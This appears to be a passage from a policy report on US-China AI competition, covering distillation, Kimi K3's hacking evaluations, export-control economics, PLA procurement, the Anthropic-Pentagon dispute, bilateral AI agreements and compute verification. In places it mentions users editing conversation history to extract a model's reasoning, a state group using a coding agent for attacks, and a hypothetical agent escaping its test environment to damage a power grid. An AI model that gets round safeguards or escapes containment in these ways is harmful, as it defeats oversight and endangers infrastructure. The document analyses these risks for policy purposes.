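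The U.S. government has mostly threatened action against distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share intelligence with American companies. It also conceded that the copied models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

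In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that helped them extract the model's reasoning. By late November, tighter blocks at Anthropic and OpenAI were delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The rule on remote access to chips also took effect in November, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each measure caused. Antitrust law has made American companies wary of exchanging information about attackers.

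Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could undercut American chip controls. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more important, because a developer still needs advanced chips to train on the answers it collects. Both can be true, since distillation reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and chip controls limit how much a developer can do with the answers.

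### Kimi K3 as an outside option

A customer who loses access to a closed model can fall back on an open-weight one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well one such model, Kimi K3, could hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

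| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Most capable U.S. closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 |

ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports the average for American models on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports GLM-5.2's score of zero. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Distillation could have this effect because American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a competitor fewer answers to copy.

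AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but most foreign customers could use only Fable, with its safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be more useful to a criminal than Fable was before Washington withdrew it. An approved defender who lost Mythos, however, would be much worse off with Kimi K3.

The results are also limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the models their initial access. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. None of these results show how well the fallback would perform in other work, such as medicine or ordinary programming.

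The fallback seems to be improving. An AISI study of other open models found that their gap with closed models on cyber tasks had shrunk in 2026, according to Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 465*. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so a customer can run the model without depending on any provider. The customer still needs chips, however. At 8 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200s. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing future versions.

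### Sovereign AI

Several governments responded to the directive by calling for *sovereign AI*, meaning models and computing power under their own control. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a joint effort with India. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recommends that European governments buy European AI and reserve some public computing power for frontier research. It also warns that hosting American services in French data centres would not prevent a cut-off.

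Europe built Galileo because the United States could deny others the use of GPS, even though the two had been allies for decades. That is an encouraging precedent for countries that want their own frontier AI models, but keeping up would be harder with AI because a leading model may be outdated within months, whereas a navigation satellite works for years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for five years, a country would need between 32 and 525 times its original budget to keep up.

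They therefore think only a few countries can realistically train leading models. They recommend that other countries run existing models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access. The German Marshall Fund also thinks full sovereignty is unattainable. It expects Europe to use its own systems for national-security data and American ones for most commercial work.

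### Whether to restrict access

The case for restricting access to frontier models rests on what they can do for an attacker. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have seen them or cut them off. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) favours controlling access to models as well as chips, since people will eventually get round any single control.

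But a broad cut-off sends users to models that no provider can monitor. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls make buyers switch, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects that some would choose Chinese AI. A cut-off also takes away a tool that allied defenders use to find flaws before attackers do, which weakens the security of the networks they share with the United States.

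The June case therefore supports narrow restrictions more than a ban on all foreigners. Anthropic's new classifier dealt with the reported technique while leaving the model available. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard process for judging such risks and for proportionate remedies. Allies would also need some assurance that their security agencies would keep access during a dispute.

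Washington could also use access as a reward. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering Beijing tightly controlled use of Mythos in exchange for restraint. Beijing would have to weigh how long the access might last and how much an American company could learn from its requests about weaknesses in Chinese software.

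## How civilian and military AI come to share goods, models and firms

When the U.S. government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, one of its legal grounds was that foreign military intelligence might use them. Governments give similar reasons for restricting chips and minerals. But armed forces now get much of their AI from companies and universities that mainly serve civilians, so a rule aimed at military use usually affects civilians too.

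### How control lists define dual-use goods

European Union law calls an item dual-use if it can serve both civil and military purposes. China's Export Control Law also counts items that help raise military potential. Taken literally, either definition covers much of modern industry. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, give the example of rare-earth magnets from Chengdu, which go into both the radar of the F-35 fighter and the seats of Tesla cars. Computer-controlled machine tools make parts for both Russian missiles and golf clubs.

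Officials therefore need a test for which goods are worth controlling. They can look at what the maker designed a good for. This works for tanks, which have no civilian market, and the United States keeps a separate Munitions List for such goods. Officials can also ask how the buyer intends to use a good, which works if the buyer is honest or has only one line of business.

Neither test works for general-purpose chips. The same Nvidia processor can train a translation program or a drone's tank-recognition software without modification. Nvidia designed it for neither task, and a cloud company that buys thousands of them may not know what its customers will do with them next year. American rules therefore rely mainly on computing power, but a computing-power threshold does not separate military chips from civilian ones. Online companies are the largest users of the strongest chips, while many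 drones use processors far below any threshold.

Customs lists are broader still. The EU publishes tables that match its dual-use controls to customs product codes. Alekseev and Lin find that the number of flagged codes rose from about 600 in 2007 to 1,200 in 2023, out of some 5,200, and that their share of world trade rose from 25 to 45 per cent. Most of this trade has nothing to do with armies, because a code that contains one controlled item also contains many harmless ones. But the 2022 expansion did add codes for air conditioners and refrigerators.

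### Which goods matter most to a foreign military

Alekseev and Lin propose an economic test for dual-use goods, rather than one based on design or purpose. In their model, each country's military buys from the same industries as households. An export tax raises prices for the foreign military, but it also raises them for buyers at home, because some of the exported goods return inside other products.

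Their illustration is American chip exports to China. Of each dollar of chips sold, roughly 20 cents' worth reaches the Chinese military, directly or inside other products. This share is the chips' *military centrality*. Another 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers in electronics, a share that Alekseev and Lin call distortion centrality. Leaving aside the ordinary profit that an exporter with market power could make from a tax, the best tax rate t satisfies

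t / (1 + t) = (w × M − D) / σ

The symbols stand for the following:

- M is the good's military centrality abroad.
- D is its distortion centrality at home.
- w is what the exporting country would pay to raise the foreign military's costs by one dollar.
- σ is the elasticity of demand, which measures how easily the buyer can find a substitute.

If M is 0.20, D is 0.10, σ is 2 and Washington values a dollar of extra cost to the Chinese military at one dollar (w = 1), the best tax is about 5 per cent. If rising tension lifted w to 4, the best tax would be 54 per cent. If China could also replace the chips more easily, so that σ was 5, it would fall to 16 per cent, because the tax would mostly drive buyers to other suppliers. A government that can only ban a good or allow it will choose a ban once the best tax is high enough.

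To rank real goods, Alekseev and Lin traced how much of each American industry's output reached the Pentagon in 2018, including sales through other industries, and divided the result by σ. They could not use actual exports to China because existing controls distort them. For example, the United States sells China no nuclear warheads, so a measure based on exports would show warheads as having no military use. They then compared their measure with two official lists. The table gives the R², the share of the variation in listing that each measure explains.

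| Measure | EU dual-use list, 2018 | U.S. export restrictions after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to the military | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Military centrality | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Military centrality divided by σ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Officials seem to consider indirect military use and the lack of substitutes, even though they have no such formula. But the high figures are average listing rates among similarly ranked goods. A single good is much harder to predict, since even one at the top of the ranking has only about a 50 per cent chance of being on the EU list. Some of the ranking is also odd. Aluminium powder comes first, and cruise ships score higher than aircraft engine parts, probably because the same industry builds warships and cruise ships.

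The measure is least helpful for AI chips. Alekseev and Lin say semiconductors rank below radio electronics because chips are easy to stockpile and to replace with civilian versions. They allow that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation, even if not for making weapons. Purchases from 2018 could hardly show this, because much of an AI chip's military value lies in the models later trained on it.

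Alekseev and Lin also applied the model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. They inferred how much each government values winning from its current defence spending. For example, if another $1 billion raised the chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points, a government satisfied with its budget would have to value victory at $10 trillion. Using this method, they estimated that the United States values victory at 2.5 times its annual GDP.

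That estimate depends heavily on how many weapons each side already has. It falls to 36 per cent of GDP if the calculation leaves out existing stockpiles, and to about 180 per cent if it includes American stockpiles but not those of allies. The United States values victory more than China does if the calculation allows military spending to change wages and other costs, but less than China does if it leaves out that effect.

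Acting alone, China can use export taxes to improve its military position relative to the United States by an estimated 2.1 per cent, while the United States can gain an estimated 1.7 per cent. If American allies join in, the American effect is three times the Chinese one. Smuggling cuts the effects by more than half. If the targeted government can make its households bear the cost, the military balance shifts by only about 0.3 per cent. Support for defence production at home is five times as effective as trade policy, because most of what a military buys is produced domestically.

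These small effects are a reason not to expect much from controls on ordinary goods. They are weaker evidence about controls on AI chips, because the model holds technology constant, and supporters of chip controls care mainly about how fast China's technology improves.

### Military-civil fusion and the PLA's suppliers

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. It serves Beijing's goals of modernising the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by 2035 and having "world-class" forces by 2049, according to Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*. American officials often cite the policy as proof that any Chinese technology company may be working for the army. Procurement records can help establish more exactly which companies are.

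The largest study of these records is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA published 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, and 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership and have no long history of defence work.

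Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still dominate by value, with the electronics group CETC and the arms maker Norinco among the leaders. Newer companies win many smaller contracts for software, data services and parts of larger systems, so counting suppliers exaggerates how far the PLA has moved beyond its old industry. Still, hundreds of commercial firms can now compete for its work, and McFaul and colleagues judge that this has made a historically inefficient sector somewhat more competitive.

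Some of the new suppliers make weapons. Tengden's TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper, is one of the first known complete military systems that the PLA has bought from a company outside the state sector, according to Defense One (2025). Other products are hard to classify as civilian or military. For example, software that coordinates robots at sea can help fishing boats find fish or China's maritime militia blockade a port.

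Universities also win military contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public contracts for AI-related military systems in 2023 and 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons. Others covered tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. The university also teaches and publishes like any other, so a foreign researcher who works with it on computer vision cannot easily tell how the results will be used.

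The PLA's requests for bids show what it hopes to buy. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests from the same two years for tools that recognise people by how they walk, recover deleted data, and create or detect deepfakes. The requests are surprisingly explicit, probably because the PLA wants to attract companies that don't already know its needs. The record is still incomplete, because the most secret projects are unlikely to appear in public tenders.

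### DeepSeek and other models in military work

Both sets of records end in 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open-weight models famous. Later documents show that the PLA took an interest almost immediately. In March 2025, two months after R1's release, a military unit in Anhui requested a cyber-training system that could work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

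Over six months of 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters itself found a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of Jamestown's. According to The Decoder's summary, Reuters also found patents and research papers on robotic dogs and drone swarms that select targets on their own, along with signs that military institutions still use Nvidia's A100 chips. Some of these chips may have reached China before Washington restricted them in October 2022.

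According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, PLA intelligence staff very likely use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images to specialise it for intelligence work.

Most of this evidence concerns intentions. A tender shows that a unit wants a system, and a patent application shows that someone has thought of one, but neither shows that the system works or that soldiers use it. The evidence also reveals little about the developers, because a contractor can adapt an open-weight model without telling the company that made it. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore shows military demand for the model, but not that DeepSeek supplies the military.

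### American AI companies and the Pentagon

American AI companies moved towards defence work in the same years, but mostly through contracts they negotiated. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

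Anthropic worked closely with defence and intelligence agencies before its dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

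The military version of Claude came with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

### The dispute over terms of use

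In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough.

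In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

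Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth determined on 3 March that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

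Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the results differ:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Law at issue | A defence-procurement statute on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 supply-chain law on manipulation by "any person" |
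| View of the risk | No reasonable basis to expect sabotage | Reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government dropped its original claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. It conceded that the model was no riskier than any other opaque AI system, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. The court concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company immediately after the ban, and that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos.

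In a similar dispute, the appeals court found the distrust reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because a company that cannot alter an installed model can still train the next version differently, and the 2018 law does not require an enemy to be involved.

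Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not from contractors' other work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

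Critics say the decision reads the law too broadly. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described a different kind of threat. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. The Pentagon's strongest argument is the narrow one that it may choose its own suppliers, which the California court also accepted. Its case for the risk label is weaker, and the label can harm a company far more than losing one contract.

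The dispute also gives armed forces a reason to prefer open-weight models, as Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). But holding the weights would not have fully solved the Pentagon's problem, because Claude was already running where Anthropic could not reach it, and the dispute was over contract terms and future versions.

### Lists of military companies

The label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic resembles measures that Washington and Beijing have long used against each other's companies. Each government keeps several lists, with different effects:

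| List | Kept by | Effect on a listed organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military companies (Section 1260H) | Pentagon | Cannot win Pentagon contracts |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for certain goods |
| Entity List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for almost any item |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | U.S. Treasury | Americans may not trade its shares |
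| Export control list | MOFCOM | May not receive Chinese dual-use goods |
| Unreliable entity list | MOFCOM | May lose trade and investment rights in China |

Alekseev and Lin ranked industries by military centrality and matched them with the companies on BIS's lists. On average, companies on the Military End-User List were in industries at the 77th percentile, and those on the Entity List were in industries at the 62nd. The Entity List covers more civilian business, partly because BIS also uses it for other purposes, such as punishing smuggling and human-rights abuses.

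The Section 1260H list defines military companies broadly. It covers companies that the PLA owns or controls and "military-civil fusion contributors", which can include companies that receive certain kinds of state support or recognition. The drone maker DJI, whose products are mostly cameras for hobbyists and filmmakers, challenged its listing. In September 2025, a federal judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons but upheld the listing, partly because DJI's drones have substantial military uses. Under that reasoning, a company can count as military because of how its customers use its products.

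China's lists have broadened similarly. They once consisted mainly of arms makers that sold to Taiwan. In June 2026, Beijing listed MP Materials, which is partly owned by the Pentagon but also makes magnets for cars. As governments invest in more civilian companies for security reasons, they give their rivals better grounds for calling those companies military.

### Whether nearly all AI should count as military

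Some argue that nearly all advanced AI should be treated as military because it is so general. A model that writes software can also write code for cyberattacks, and the PLA can use any model that a Chinese company publishes. CSET concludes from the PLA's requests that looser American export controls would help China develop military AI, since the PLA both seeks American-designed chips and uses models trained on them. On this view, asking whether a particular shipment of chips is for civilians is pointless, because a civilian developer's next model will reach the PLA anyway.

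One argument against a broad rule is that it might achieve little. Bresnick, one of the researchers behind the procurement study, said that the range of technologies in it shows how limited America's power to constrain the PLA is. He also sees momentum in Washington for a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. In an earlier review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts worried about technical obstacles to using AI in war. If the PLA adopts AI slowly, a broad ban harms civilians immediately for a military benefit that may come much later.

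The political scientist Mariya Grinberg's account of why countries keep trading with their enemies during wars suggests a way to test these claims. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, she explains that governments compare how long an enemy needs to turn a good into military power with how long they expect the war to last. Britain expected a short war in 1914, so at first it let companies keep selling cotton, jute and steel to Germany.

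AI products differ widely on this test. An army can use a finished targeting system immediately. An open-weight model takes longer because contractors must connect it to military data and equipment, but the Anhui tender shows that this work can begin within weeks. AI chips take longer still if a developer must first train a model on them, although an army can immediately use them to run a model it already has. The test supports strict controls on finished systems in all circumstances, but on chips mainly if a conflict is years away or may last for years, which would leave time to turn them into military power.

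Military needs are also partly distinct. A field unit may have no internet connection, and its commanders need to know how a system behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it. Grogan expects classified AI to separate permanently from commercial AI, with its own data and rules. If that happens, governments could control the specialised systems and leave most commercial AI alone. The American record only partly supports this forecast. Claude Gov was a separate product, but a commercial developer built it, and the government was discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work even while it fought Anthropic in court.

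Restrictions are easiest to enforce on finished systems, military data and the contractors that combine them. Procurement records name many of these contractors, although a determined buyer can avoid detection by using a new company. Restrictions are much harder to enforce on chips and general models, where governments can only weigh military harm against civilian cost. In Alekseev and Lin's illustration, a complete ban on American chip sales would stop 80 cents of other trade for every 20 cents' worth of chips it kept from the Chinese military.

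## What the rivalry does to agreements on AI safety and military AI

Export rules cannot keep general-purpose AI away from a rival's military without also blocking much civilian trade. Washington and Beijing could instead agree on limits that apply to both, but people who want such limits disagree about whether chip controls help. Supporters of the controls argue that a lead in computing power gives American developers time to be careful, and that inspectors could verify compliance with a limit by counting chips. Critics reply that the controls intensify the race, weaken regulation at home and make cooperation look like surrender.

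### Whether a lead buys time for caution

A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months testing a new model and still release it first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described the lead that chip controls give democracies as a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrict.

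In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. IFP estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. If Chinese developers did not wait, a single pause would use up 30 to 45 per cent of that lead, and two pauses of 90 days or three of 60 would use up about nine-tenths of it. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers that distil American models would have to wait for new ones to copy. Still, a lead of this size allows only occasional pauses unless China slows down too.

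A lead over China also does not require anyone to be cautious. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, so each has reason to hurry no matter how far behind China is. Amodei therefore wants a law that would make frontier developers assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

The Trump administration wants the lead in AI for another purpose, cyber defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By that reasoning, giving up some of the lead to be more cautious would make the United States less safe.

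### Whether the race weakens regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if the lead will last, regulation slows developers considerably, and faster development makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

The evidence against a lasting lead is mixed. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The gap is wider on harder tests, such as the hacking tests of Kimi K3. Abiri also argues that clear regulation can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

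American politicians have used China as an argument against regulation. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race, but the ban did not become law. President Trump had already revoked an order that made developers report their largest training runs. But companies and politicians also have other reasons to oppose regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, so the China argument may sometimes be a convenient justification.

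The rivalry has also led to more government intervention, such as the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Competition with China seems to favour restrictions on foreigners over safety rules that bind American developers.

Abiri's argument concerns rivalry in general, so it counts against chip controls only if they make the rivalry worse. The controls may do this by speeding up China's efforts to build substitutes, but American politicians could still invoke China if the controls ended.

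### What the two governments have agreed

Chip controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about safety. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they discussed AI anyway. Their agreements so far have asked little of either side:

| Date | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The role of AI in warning, planning and communications |
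| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | What the guardrails are and which decisions need a human |

President Biden and President Xi reached the 2024 understanding in Peru. Their statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the website AI Prompt Packs describes it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. An officer who approved a launch because of an AI system's false alarm would still comply with the statement. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries agree on specific red lines.

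The September agreement grew out of the Beijing summit in May, where the leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Quartz (2026), Bessent hoped to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, while China wanted technical rather than political talks. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

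The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the two countries commit to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

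An incident channel could be useful even if the two countries agree on nothing else. If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the incident for an attack. Participants in a Tsinghua CISS dialogue have raised this danger. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and share technical details to support its account.

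Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about them. China also divides the work among many ministries. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side concentrated on security and technical risks at the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, while China seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship.

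In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical benefit.

The November agreement is the vaguest. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

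Describing the military part, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone's choice of target. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which might allow a drone to select its own target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is an appeal rather than a joint commitment.

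### How inspectors could check a limit

A government will hesitate to accept a costly limit if it cannot tell whether its rival is cheating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and inspectors can estimate how much computation a given number of chips could have done:

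Training computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed × seconds

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A data centre with 758 Nvidia H100s, just over the threshold in the November rule, can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach the treaty limit in 77 days at full speed, or in 193 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. If inspectors knew that the site had been running for only two months and was not linked to other data centres, they could rule out a violation without seeing any code.

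A fixed limit on computation would soon lose its meaning. The computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown about 16-fold every two years. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Today's rules also rely on figures that developers report themselves.

Inspectors could check those figures in several ways, but Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed:

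| Tool | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss privately run data centres |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate evasion |
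| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
| Counters built into chips | Need research and development | No working prototype of a secure version |

Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but that accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the software classified 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Inspectors would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

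**Location checks** time a chip's reply to a server at a known place to work out the maximum distance between them. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. At the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds must be within 900 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The checks would help find smuggled chips unless someone had extracted the key. They would not show who was using the chips, so a Malaysian data centre serving Chinese customers would pass.

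**Usage counters** inside the chip could record how much computation the chip has done. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator might be able to alter them through the chip's control software. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when its licence runs out. The blocks would use up to 40,000 transistors each and take up at most 0.5 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. A single processor is easier to protect, but an attacker would have only one target to defeat, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

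**Tamper evidence** matters because a government with good laboratories could probably defeat any protection on a chip it owns. Ansari therefore proposes the standard that international nuclear inspectors use. They know something is wrong when they find a broken seal, although the seals do not make cheating impossible.

### Why separate hardware makes checking harder

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI computing power and TSMC manufactures much of it, so a few companies could add counters to most new chips. Every independent Chinese chipmaker makes this harder. Beijing would have to require Huawei to install counters too, and American inspectors would need to understand Huawei's chips well enough to trust the readings.

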